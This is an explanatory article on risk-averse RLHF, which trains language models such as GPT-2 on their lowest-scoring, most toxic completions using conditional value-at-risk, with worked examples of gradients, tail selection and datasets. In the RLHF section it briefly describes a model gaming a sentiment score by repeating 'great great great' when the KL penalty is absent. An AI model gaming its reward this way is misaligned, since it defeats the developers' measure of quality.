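# Training language models against their worst outputs: conditional value-at-risk in RLHF for toxicity

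## What is conditional value-at-risk, and why apply it to a toxicity score?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of a random quantity over its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave investors a practical way to build portfolios that lose less in bad times. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models to reduce toxic text (insults, slurs, threats). A model may produce such text so rarely that its average behaviour looks fine. The paper's method, risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), therefore focuses on improving the lowest-scoring outputs, whereas standard training raises the average score of all outputs.

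### Prompts, completions and scores

A language model completes a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model used in most of the experiments of Chaudhary and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different completions on different runs. Their toxicity can vary too, so a model has a distribution of toxicity levels rather than a single one. A few completions can be toxic while most are harmless.

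Researchers score thousands of outputs with a toxicity classifier, a separate model trained on comments labelled by people. A widely used one is the Perspective API. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts* that its score is an estimated probability that a text is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. They call a text toxic when the score passes 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues use an open classifier, toxic-bert, and report signed scores that can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, with higher meaning less toxic. A fragment from a Wikipedia discussion page that opens with the heading "Crap Article" gets −2.57 on this scale, and a bland continuation about article titles gets +1.36. From here on, R stands for a score of this kind, and higher is always better.

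Classifier mistakes matter more than usual when training concentrates on the lowest scores. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgement and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 human-written documents, but 0.65 on 100 passages from GPT-2. Toxicity detectors also rely heavily on swearwords, and they overrate the toxicity of African American English and of plain statements such as "I'm a gay man". The "worst outputs" in a risk-averse method are therefore the ones a classifier scores worst, which differ somewhat from those that would hurt people most.

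### RLHF and the average it maximises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard three-step procedure for adjusting a language model towards what people want. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good text. Next, people compare pairs of completions, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model assigns each completion a number r, such that the probability of preferring completion 1 to completion 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Finally, the language model generates completions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring completions more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues change only this last step, and they replace the reward model with an existing classifier. The human feedback in their toxicity experiments therefore consists of the labels used to train the classifier.

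The last step maximises

E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that came out of the first step. E[R] is the mean score over prompts and completions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mean of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the completions y that π generates for prompts x. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours text that is improbable under π_ref. Without this KL penalty the score is easy to game. A model could meet every gloomy film review with "great great great", a failure that Chaudhary and colleagues looked for in their sentiment task. Such a string is very improbable under the reference model, so the penalty makes it expensive.

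The algorithm applies the penalty at each token but adds the score only at the end of the completion. Chaudhary and colleagues start the penalty's weight, β, at 0.2 and aim for a divergence of 6. After each iteration, β rises if the measured divergence is above the target and falls if it is below, by at most about a quarter of a per cent.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm usually used to update the model's weights from the scores. In each iteration, the current model completes a batch of prompts, 128 in these experiments, and the classifier scores the results. An extra output on the network, the critic, estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO uses these estimates and the actual rewards to compute each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than expected. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage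 and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. PPO makes several passes over the same batch (four here), so the model drifts away from the version that wrote the completions. To limit this drift, PPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one to a narrow range around 1. It stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the returns, with similar clipping.

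### The quantile, VaR and CVaR

Suppose a batch of ten completions gets these scores:

4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −2, −4

The mean is 1.6, and apart from the KL penalty that is the figure RLHF tries to raise. Now let the concern be the worst 30% of outputs, and write α = 0.3 for that fraction, the risk level. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the score, the smallest value z for which at least a fraction α of outcomes lie at or below z:

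VaR_α(R) = min{z : P(R ≤ z) ≥ α}

Three of the ten scores lie at or below 1, so the VaR is 1. CVaR is the mean of the outcomes at or below that threshold:

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)]

In this example, it is (1 − 2 − 4)/3, or about −1.67. When α = 1, the tail is the whole batch and CVaR equals the mean, so ordinary RLHF is a special case. As α shrinks, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome.

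CVaR has two sign conventions. Work on risk-averse reinforcement learning, such as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), usually measures returns, where higher is better, and maximises CVaR over the worst fraction α. People in finance usually measure losses, minimise CVaR, and quote the fraction of cases outside the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common levels. A "95% CVaR" in a bank and α = 0.05 here therefore describe the same 5% of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, introducing CVaR as an expected cost above a quantile and later defining it as an expected return below one. In finance, CVaR is also called expected shortfall.

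When scores are tied, the average of all scores at or below the VaR can differ from the CVaR. At α = 0.4, the tail of the ten-score batch should hold four scores, but two completions share the fourth-lowest score, 2. The VaR is 2, and the five scores at or below it have a mean of −0.2. The correct CVaR is −0.75, the mean of the worst four. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, stress that with discrete data CVaR generally differs from the average beyond the threshold. The proper definition counts only enough of the tied scores to fill the tail, even if that means counting a fraction of a score. For continuous scores, the two calculations agree.

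The score R varies both because prompts differ and because a model's completions of one prompt differ. If the completions that scored −2 and −4 above both continue the same toxic prefix, a tail taken over the whole batch reflects that prefix more than the model's occasional bad completions of an ordinary one. Chaudhary and colleagues pool prompts and completions in this way. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the CVaR of the completions' scores for each prompt and then averages over prompts. The two objectives can favour different models.

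### CVaR as a maximum over a threshold

The definition of CVaR depends on a quantile, and the quantile moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty by writing CVaR as the solution of a small optimisation problem. In the convention used here it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α)·E[(η − R)₊] }

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η is a candidate threshold. Scores above it contribute nothing to the expectation, and scores below it contribute the distance by which they fall short. For the ten scores at α = 0.3:

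| η | Total shortfall below η | Mean shortfall | η − (mean shortfall)/0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.6 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.8 | −1.67 |
| 2 | 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 | 1.1 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 7 = 16 | 1.6 | −2.33 |

The maximum is −1.67, the CVaR found above by averaging the worst three scores.

Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also deepens the shortfall of every score below η, which subtracts that amount times the fraction of scores below η, divided by α. Raising η therefore increases the total while that fraction is smaller than α and decreases it once the fraction is larger, so the best η is the α-quantile, the VaR. When that value is substituted into the formula, the threshold cancels, leaving the mean of the tail. In the ten-score batch, any η from 1 to 2 does equally well because no score lies strictly between them. Acerbi and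 Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that in general the optimal thresholds fill the interval between the lower and upper α-quantiles. VaR, as defined above, is the lower end.

The formula lets an optimiser adjust the threshold and the decision together, without first sorting outcomes to find the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev, working on portfolios, showed that when the loss is a convex function of the decision, the joint problem is also convex, so any local optimum is global. This guarantee doesn't extend to language models, because their loss is not convex in the network's weights, but the formula can still be used. Liu and colleagues base their training method on it and use a small network to predict the threshold η.

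### What the average leaves out

An improved model might raise both 4s in the same ten scores to 6, or it might raise the −4 to 0. Either change lifts the mean from 1.6 to 2.0, so the two are equal on E[R]. CVaR at α = 0.3 stays at −1.67 after the first change but rises to −0.33 after the second.

This offsetting motivated RA-RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues observe that good outputs can make up for bad ones in an expectation, and they apply this criticism both to plain RLHF and to methods that cap expected harm. Liu and colleagues repeat the point. Ordinary RLHF does still reward improving the −4, since a point gained there counts as much as a point gained anywhere else. But it gives the −4 no priority, so if points are easier to gain on completions that are already acceptable, training may improve those instead.

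The mean hides bad completions even more when they are rare. Imagine that one completion in a hundred scores −4 and all the others score 3. The bad one lowers the mean by only 0.07, which could easily be lost in training noise, while CVaR at α = 0.01 is −4. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on Google's language model of that name, says that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications.

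### Why the quantile alone is not enough

VaR also describes the tail and is simpler than CVaR, but it ignores how far scores fall below the threshold. If the −4 in the batch became −10, the VaR at α = 0.3 would still be 1, while CVaR would fall from −1.67 to −3.67. Training on VaR can even reward a model when its worst output gets worse. If the 1 became a 2 while the −4 became −10, VaR would rise from 1 to 2. This makes VaR a poor objective for toxicity, where much of what matters is the difference between a rude remark and a threat.

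A more formal argument for CVaR is that it is coherent. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. In the version Acerbi and Tasche use, a position that never loses has no positive risk; adding a sure gain lowers the risk by that gain; doubling a position doubles its risk; and the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate the last property, subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two bonds that never default together. If each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and we look at the worst 5% of cases, the VaR of each bond alone is 0, because 4% is less than 5%. Together, the bonds have an 8% chance of losing 100, so their VaR is 100. CVaR is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Similarly, if insults and threats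 each appeared in 4% of a model's completions, and never in the same one, a developer who checked them separately would find that both passed a 5% quantile test, even though 8% of completions were harmful.

*Subadditivity re-examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and concludes that coherence alone does not justify adopting a more complicated measure. This argument has some force for language models, since most of this work trains on a single score from one classifier and does not add up separate risks. Sensitivity to severity is the better reason for choosing CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues mention a further benefit of coherence, which is that maximising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. CVaR is the lowest mean an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any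 outcome's probability by more than 1/α. In the ten-score batch, the adversary would put a third of the weight on each of 1, −2 and −4. A model with a good CVaR is therefore protected, up to that factor, against users whose requests bring out its bad completions more often than the training prompts did.

CVaR's sensitivity to severity also makes it sensitive to errors in the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data when the tail is poorly modeled. With a toxicity score, the tail depends on how a classifier scores the most extreme texts. If the gap between −2 and −4 reflects the number of swearwords more than the harm done, that error would directly affect training with CVaR, but mostly not with VaR.

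### Where the toxic prefixes come from

To study the tail, researchers need prompts that provoke toxic output. Toxic text is fairly rare online, so a random sample of web sentences would contain little of it. Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts by sampling sentences according to their toxicity. They scored sentences from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit with Perspective, then drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the score, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, using the first half as the prompt for a model to continue and keeping the second as a record of what the human author wrote. Half of the full sentences came from the top two bands, which count as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts are toxic on their own, because the toxicity often appears in the second half of the sentence.

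The dataset showed that even harmless prompts can lead to toxic text. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 completions per prompt from five models. At least one completion was toxic for 48% of the non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 and 50% with the much larger GPT-3. For toxic prompts, the figures were 88% and 87%. The rate per completion can still be low. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per completion would produce GPT-2's 48%. Some of the prompts that led to toxic completions contained only harmless text, such as an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase like "full of". The models date from 2020 or earlier and had no safety training, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

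The other main source is a set of comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Jigsaw, an Alphabet subsidiary, released them for a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Human raters had marked each comment for six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Chaudhary and colleagues use only the broad toxic label. They prompt the model with up to the first 8 tokens of a comment and have it generate up to 32 more. With RealToxicityPrompts, they use prefixes of up to 32 tokens and have the model generate 32 more.

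The Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts training sets are both 70% non-toxic and 30% toxic, and the test sets are split evenly. Jigsaw has 36,973 training items and 7,708 test items, and RealToxicityPrompts has 57,983 and 8,698. Toxic prefixes are therefore far more common in these experiments than in ordinary text. Toxic-bert, which scores the completions, was trained on comments from the same Kaggle competition as the Jigsaw data.

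## How does the training update change?

Ordinary RLHF updates the model on every completion in a batch. RA-RLHF scores the whole batch but updates the model on only the lowest-scoring completions. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived the exact update for raising CVaR a decade earlier, in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). Chaudhary and colleagues present that update in their paper but run a simplified algorithm, and the differences affect which completions become more likely.

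### The gradient of an average

Training changes the model's weights in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the average score, the gradient is

∇E[R] = E[(R − b)·∇log π(y|x)]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that most increases the probability of completion y after prompt x. The update makes y more likely if R − b is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger |R − b| gives a stronger update. Since a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, ∇log π(y|x) is a sum with one term per token.

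Subtracting any constant baseline b from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the model's probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero over the completions it generates. A good choice of b makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The batch mean is a common baseline, and PPO uses the critic's estimates.

### The exact gradient of CVaR

The threshold formula for CVaR gives a short route to its gradient. Write q for the VaR, which is the best threshold. A small change in the model also moves q, but q sits at the top of a curve, where a small shift makes no difference to the height. So q can stay fixed while we differentiate. What remains is an average, the mean shortfall below q, and the ordinary gradient applies to it with −(q − R)₊/α in place of the score. Completions above q have no shortfall and drop out:

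∇CVaR_α(R) = E[(R − q)·∇log π(y|x) | R ≤ q]

Tamar and colleagues reached the same formula by differentiating the average over the tail directly and keeping track of how the tail's edge moves. Their proof assumes a bounded score with a continuous distribution. To estimate the gradient from a batch of B completions, sort the scores and take the one in position αB from the bottom, rounding up. This is the empirical quantile q̂. Then compute

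(1/(αB)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q̂)·∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), summed over the completions with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

In the ten-score batch with α = 0.3, αB is 3 and q̂ is 1. The weights on ∇log π compare with those of an ordinary update as follows:

| Score | Ordinary update, (R − 1.6)/10 | Exact CVaR update, (R − 1)/3 if R ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (two completions) | +0.24 | 0 |
| 3 (three completions) | +0.14 | 0 |
| 2 (two completions) | +0.04 | 0 |
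| 1 | −0.06 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.36 | −1.00 |
| −4 | −0.56 | −1.67 |

The exact update has no positive weights, so the model never learns directly from a good example. The update lowers the probability of the −4 completion most and the −2 completion less, and it does not push the completion at the threshold in either direction.

When a training step lowers one token's probability, it raises the raw outputs for the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to the tokens that were already most likely. If these are clean, making toxic text less likely produces clean text, so the result depends a good deal on the starting model.

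### Why the baseline has to be the quantile

Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary gradient to the worst completions with an arbitrary baseline, an approach they call naive, does not give the same result. A constant baseline cancels only when the average covers everything the model generates. The average of ∇log π over the tail alone is not zero, and it points in the direction that makes the tail completions more likely as a group. Changing the baseline therefore adds a push towards or away from the tail.

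They illustrate the point with a score that follows a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, taking α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises CVaR by one, so the true gradient is always 1. Without a baseline, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.80θ (their appendix mistakenly prints a plus sign), so the update has the wrong sign once θ exceeds 1.25. At θ = 3, for instance, nearly all scores in the worse half are still positive, so an update without a baseline makes those completions more likely and lowers the mean.

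The update can again use any constant baseline if it includes the whole batch, with every score above q replaced by q. Running the ordinary update on these capped scores gives the same expected gradient as before, up to the factor 1/α. In the ten-score batch, the capped scores are eight 1s, a −2 and a −4, with a mean of 0.2. Subtracting that mean and dividing by 3 gives +0.27 for each of the eight better completions, −0.73 for the −2 and −1.40 for the −4. An update can therefore reinforce good text and still be exact for CVaR if it treats all completions above the threshold alike.

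### How well the exact gradient works

The estimate from a finite batch is slightly biased, because the empirical quantile is a biased estimate of the true one. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B. Their proof that training converges requires the batch to keep growing, although it can grow as slowly as the fourth power of the logarithm of the iteration number. Practical training runs, including those of RA-RLHF, use a fixed batch size, so the convergence proof doesn't cover them.

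The method was tested on Tetris, with the scoring changed so that clearing several lines at once earned many more points than clearing them singly. Both the CVaR method and an ordinary policy gradient started from the same partly trained controller. Each CVaR update used 1,000 games with α = 0.05. The CVaR controller ended with a lower average score than the ordinary one but a better average over its worst 5% of games, mostly because it avoided deep wells. These are narrow gaps that earn many points if the right piece arrives but raise the pile in the meantime. CVaR is meant to make this trade, although a Tetris controller with a small set of hand-chosen features is very different from a language model.

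*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes this approach as common and practical, but treats the large number of samples it needs as the main problem. It also notes that the CVaR of a whole sequence does not break down into separate CVaRs for its steps. A risk-averse update therefore has to be based on the risk of whole completions rather than of each token separately.

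Tied scores are another problem. If every completion in the tail has the same score, R − q̂ is zero for all of them and the gradient vanishes, as Greenberg and colleagues point out. Exact ties are unlikely with a classifier that returns finely graded scores, but tail scores that are close together would still produce a weak signal.

### RA-RLHF step by step

Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tune GPT-2 by ordinary supervised learning on the clean part of the data, meaning non-toxic text for the toxicity tasks and positive reviews for the sentiment task. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model. Each iteration then runs as follows:

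1. Sample B = 128 prompts and generate one completion, or rollout, for each.
2. Score every rollout with the classifier.
3. Sort the rollouts by score and keep the B₀ lowest. B₀ starts at 128 and gradually shrinks to αB, rounded up. With the α of 0.2 used for Jigsaw, that is 26 rollouts.
4. On the kept rollouts, compute each token's KL-penalised reward and its advantage, as in ordinary RLHF. Then whiten the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
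5. Update the model and the critic with PPO on the kept rollouts.
6. Adjust β according to the divergence measured on the kept rollouts.

If B₀ stayed at 128 throughout, this would be ordinary RLHF. The only addition is the selection step, which takes almost no compute. Everything after it is standard PPO on a smaller batch of worse outputs, so the method is easy to add to existing code. Chaudhary and colleagues built their implementation on TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library.

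They describe the selection as a simplified version of the exact method, which they say would ideally compute the empirical quantile and keep the rollouts below it. Keeping a fixed number is almost the same, and has the small advantage of leaving exactly the intended number of rollouts when scores are tied. But their objective, the average KL-penalised return over the kept rollouts, no longer contains the quantile. The exact gradient used q̂ both to choose the completions and to weight them, and RA-RLHF keeps the selection but drops the weighting.

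### What happens without the quantile baseline

PPO supplies its own baseline through the critic and the whitening. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the critic's estimates are all equal and the KL penalty is negligible. The kept scores in the ten-score batch are 1, −2 and −4, with a mean of −1.67:

| Kept score | Exact weight before scaling, R − q̂ | Centred weight, R − mean of kept scores |
|---|---|---|
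| 1 | 0 | +2.67 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.33 |
| −4 | −5 | −2.33 |

The exact update pushes the completion that scored 1 neither up nor down, but after centring that completion gets the strongest push of the three, upwards. The exact update clearly discourages the completion that scored −2, but after centring it is barely affected. If the kept scores were −2, −3 and −4, centring would reinforce the completion that scored −2 because it is the least toxic of the three. This analysis is based on the procedure as Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, and their released code could differ in detail.

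The centred update corresponds to a sensible objective, though a different one from CVaR. Averaged over many batches, it is the gradient of the mean score among completions at or below a fixed threshold, E[R | R ≤ q] with q frozen at its current value. CVaR averages over a fixed fraction of completions, so it improves both when bad completions become milder and when they become rarer. The mean below a fixed threshold also improves when bad completions become milder, but it does not change if they all become rarer in equal proportion. It can even improve when bad completions become more common. In the example, making the completion that scored 1 more common raises this mean, even if the extra probability comes from completions that scored 4.

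The two gradients will often still broadly agree. In the normal example of Tamar and colleagues, the centred gradient is 0.36 for every θ, while the true gradient is 1. The centred gradient is too small but always has the right sign, unlike the version with no baseline. Its size matters little because whitening rescales the advantages. The threshold also moves during training, so a completion reinforced for being the least bad in one iteration may be among the worst a few iterations later and be penalised. While B₀ is still the full batch, centring is harmless because the baseline can be any constant.

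The critic also changes the update. Once B₀ has shrunk, the critic is trained only on bad endings, so it learns to predict the return of completions that end up in the tail. For example, the model might usually complete a half-finished sentence politely but occasionally turn it into an insult. A critic trained on the whole batch would predict a good score for that sentence, so the first insulting word would get a large negative advantage. A critic trained on the tail would already predict a bad score, so the word's advantage would be near zero. The tail-trained critic could also give a very toxic completion a positive advantage. If it predicts −4.5 for a vicious prefix and the completion scores −4, the advantage is positive because the score is higher than predicted, whereas the exact update would sharply reduce that completion's probability. How often this happens depends on how well the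 critic fits, and the critic retains some of what it learned from the full batches at the start.

An exact version would not be hard to build, since q̂ is the highest score in the kept set. Some evidence suggests that a closer approximation performs better. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model at each risk level with a gradient based on the threshold formula, and in most cases these models beat RA-RLHF models trained at the same level. They suggest that hard selection of the tail may be less effective. But their method also has a different objective and uses a learned threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much the baseline contributes.

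### The KL penalty on the kept rollouts

RA-RLHF measures the KL divergence only on the kept rollouts, not on everything the model generates, which can be misleading. Suppose the reference model produces toxic completions 20% of the time and training has cut this to 10%, with nothing else changed. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is −0.69 for a toxic completion and +0.12 for a clean one. The true KL divergence is the average of these values weighted by how often the trained model produces each type, which is 0.04. Measured on the toxic completions alone, it would be −0.69, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

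Such a reading would cause the adjustment of β to weaken the penalty. The opposite can also happen, because the worst scores come largely from toxic prefixes, and training may have moved the model furthest from its reference on those prompts. Either way, the effect is limited, because the cap on each adjustment lets β at most roughly halve or double over the 288 iterations of the Jigsaw run. More directly, the discarded rollouts, up to 80% of the batch, no longer pull the model back towards the reference. If the model's ordinary completions start to drift, the update does not correct them until they score badly enough to enter the tail.

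Which completions count as worst also depends on whether they are sorted by raw score or by the score minus the KL penalty. Suppose β = 0.2. A toxic completion with a score of −1 and a log-ratio of −5 has a penalised score of 0. A harmless completion with a score of 1 that is improbable under the reference model, with a log-ratio of 15, has a penalised score of −2. Sorting by raw score ranks the toxic completion lower, while sorting by penalised score ranks the harmless one lower. Sorting by penalised score would therefore select completions partly for being unlike the reference model's output.

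RA-RLHF probably ranks rollouts by their raw scores, without the penalty. Chaudhary and colleagues say they calculate each rollout's return "using the fixed reward model", and their formal definition of return leaves out the penalty. However, they later use "return" for the penalised sum when they discuss training stability. Liu and colleagues say that RA-RLHF ranks rollouts by their rewards, but they write its objective as a CVaR of the penalised score.

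On that reading, RA-RLHF selects rollouts by one quantity and trains on another, so even with the right baseline its update would not be the exact gradient of either quantity's CVaR. Sorting by the penalised score would not fully fix this, because the penalty depends on the model's weights, and differentiating it adds a term that averages to zero over the whole distribution but not over the tail. The gradient derived by Liu and colleagues includes this term. The term has the same effect as lowering every score in the tail by β, which is only 0.2 at the start of training, so omitting it matters much less than replacing the quantile baseline.

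### Which tail does the update select?

RA-RLHF pools the rollouts of a whole batch, whereas Liu and colleagues average a separate CVaR for each prompt, an objective that they attribute to RA-RLHF as well. To see how the two differ, take α = 0.2 and two prompts with five completions each:

- Prompt A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0
- Prompt B: −1, −1, −2, −2, −4

The pooled tail contains two of the ten scores, −4 and one of the −2s, so the pooled CVaR is −3. Both come from prompt B. The per-prompt tail contains the single worst completion of each prompt, 0 and −4, so the average is −2. Prompt A's one failure now counts as much as prompt B's. The following changes show what each objective rewards:

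| Change | Pooled CVaR | Average of per-prompt CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −2 |
| A's 0 becomes 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Both of B's −2s become −1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| B's −4 becomes −2 | −2 | −1 |

The pooled objective does not improve when training fixes a rare failure on an otherwise safe prompt. The per-prompt average does not improve when a bad prompt's typical completion gets better but its worst completion stays the same. Improving the worst completion of a bad prompt is the only one of these changes that improves both objectives.

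The pooled CVaR can never be higher than the per-prompt average. To see why, write the threshold formula for one prompt x as

f(x, η) = η − (1/α)·E[(η − R)₊ | x]

The pooled CVaR is the highest average of f over prompts that a single shared threshold η can give. The per-prompt CVaR maximizes f separately for each prompt and then averages the results. It is never lower than the pooled CVaR, because the shared threshold is also an option for every prompt. In the example, the best shared threshold is −2, which gives −2 for prompt A and −4 for prompt B, an average of −3. With separate thresholds, prompt A reaches 0 at η = 0 and the maximum for prompt B is still −4, so the average rises to −2. The two objectives are equal when one threshold is best for every prompt, for example when all prompts have the same distribution of scores.

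In the robust reading of CVaR, pooling lets the adversary reweight prompts as well as completions, so it can make toxic prefixes far more common than they were in training. Under the per-prompt average, the adversary can't change the mix of prompts and can only make each prompt's bad completions more frequent. Both objectives therefore protect against unlucky sampling, and pooling also protects against hostile users.

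Pooling fits the aim of RA-RLHF's designers. In their conference slides for *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues object that the ordinary expectation "does not tackle the worst case prompts". Greenberg and colleagues also pool, ranking episodes from different environments together. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a maze in which a guard sometimes demands payment. The agent cannot control whether the guard is there, and the worst episodes reflect both the guard's presence and the agent's choice of path. In RLHF, the prompt corresponds to the guard and the completion to the path.

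The drawback is that toxic prompts can crowd out all others. A typical batch of 128 contains about 38 toxic prefixes, and at α = 0.2 the algorithm keeps 26 rollouts. If toxic prefixes always produced the worst scores, they would fill the tail, and a rare insult after a harmless prompt would never enter the update. In practice, the opening of a comment labelled toxic may be innocuous, and harmless prefixes can also lead to toxic text, but the selection still clearly favours bad prompts. The usual argument for CVaR, that a good average can hide an occasional terrible completion, supports the per-prompt objective at least as well as the one RA-RLHF optimizes.

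### How many completions each objective needs

Pooling works with one completion per prompt because each completion is compared with those for other prompts in the batch. RA-RLHF relies on this. Its 288 Jigsaw iterations of 128 prompts total 36,864, almost exactly the size of the training set, so the model completes each prompt about once. A single completion isn't enough to tell whether a score of −4 is typical or rare for that prompt.

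Estimating a per-prompt tail by sorting requires several completions of the same prompt. With only one, that completion is the whole tail, and averaging the tails over prompts gives the ordinary mean. Five completions at α = 0.2 are enough to estimate the CVaR, as in the example above, but not to improve it with the exact gradient. The tail then holds a single score, which is also the empirical quantile, so its weight is zero. A nonzero update requires a second score in the tail, which takes at least six completions per prompt at α = 0.2 and at least 21 at α = 0.05.

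Liu and colleagues relax this requirement by predicting the threshold from the prompt, so that what the model learns on one prompt can help with similar ones. They still draw several completions for each prompt. They show that with B prompts and N completions per prompt, the error of their gradient estimate is on the order of 1/(BN) + 1/B. Extra completions reduce only the first term, whereas extra prompts reduce both.

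## Why start from the average and move to the tail gradually?

RA-RLHF starts as ordinary RLHF and later narrows its updates to the lowest-scoring rollouts. A model trained only on its worst attempts may never learn from a good one, so it can get stuck. Greenberg and colleagues called this problem blindness to success and proposed the soft-risk schedule to address it, which Chaudhary and colleagues adapted for language models. The problem ruins training in some mazes and simulators. Whether it threatens toxicity training depends largely on how the classifier's scores are distributed, and the RA-RLHF experiments barely test whether it does.

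### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues use the Guarded Maze, the maze with the occasional guard mentioned earlier, to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts in the lower left of an 8 × 8 grid and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses 1 point per step, up to a limit of 32 points. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, while the long path avoids the zone. When the guard is present, an agent that crosses the zone loses a random number of points, 32 on average, so the average loss from crossing is 6.4 points over all episodes.

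With α = 0.05, three training methods led to three different behaviours:

| Training method | Behaviour learned | Mean score | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | Avoids the guard, never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
| Full method of Greenberg and colleagues | Long path | 2 | −7 |

The long path's average score is 2 points lower than the short path's, but its CVaR is 56 points higher. The short path's CVaR is so low because its worst 5% of episodes are the quarter of guarded episodes with the largest payments. The payments follow an exponential distribution, so they average about 76 points in that quarter.

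CVaR training missed the long path, even though that path has by far the best CVaR. Each update used a batch of 400 episodes and kept the worst 20. Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long path. The other 20%, about 80 episodes per batch, didn't reach it and scored −32 or lower. A successful long-path episode can't score below −16, because it earns 16 points and loses at most 32. The worst 20 were therefore all failures, so the long-path episodes never entered the update.

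The updates taught the agent to avoid the guard. As short-path episodes became rarer, the long path's share of the batch grew, reaching as much as 50% around the 15th iteration, but no long-path episode was among the worst 20. From about the 10th iteration, the worst 20 episodes in most batches were all failures with the same score of −32, so the exact CVaR gradient in those batches was zero.

### Tail barriers and the chance of escape

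Greenberg and colleagues say a model has a tail barrier of width β if the worst β fraction of its outcomes all have the same score. (In this section only, β is the width of the barrier rather than the weight of the KL penalty.) In the maze, the barrier grew to a width of 0.9.

Training stalls when the barrier is wider than α. Suppose a batch of ten completions scores

4, 4, 3, 2, 1, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3

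and α = 0.3. The barrier's width is 0.5, and the empirical quantile is −3. The five better completions are above the quantile and the five worst are exactly at it, so every weight in the exact update is zero. CVaR would improve if the model produced the −3 completions less than 30% of the time. But a small training step might reduce their share only from 50% to 49%, and then the worst 30% would still all score −3. A gradient measures only the effect of small steps, so it gives no direction.

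Luck could still break the deadlock. If a batch happened to contain unusually few barrier outcomes, its empirical quantile would lie above the barrier and the update would no longer be zero. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues limits the chance of this happening at any point in n training steps:

P(escape within n steps) ≤ n·exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the batch size. The proof counts outcomes. A batch contains βN barrier outcomes on average, and escape requires fewer than αN. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, limits the probability of such a batch to exp(−2N(β − α)²). Until one occurs, the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change, so every batch comes from the same distribution. Adding up the probabilities over n steps gives the factor n.

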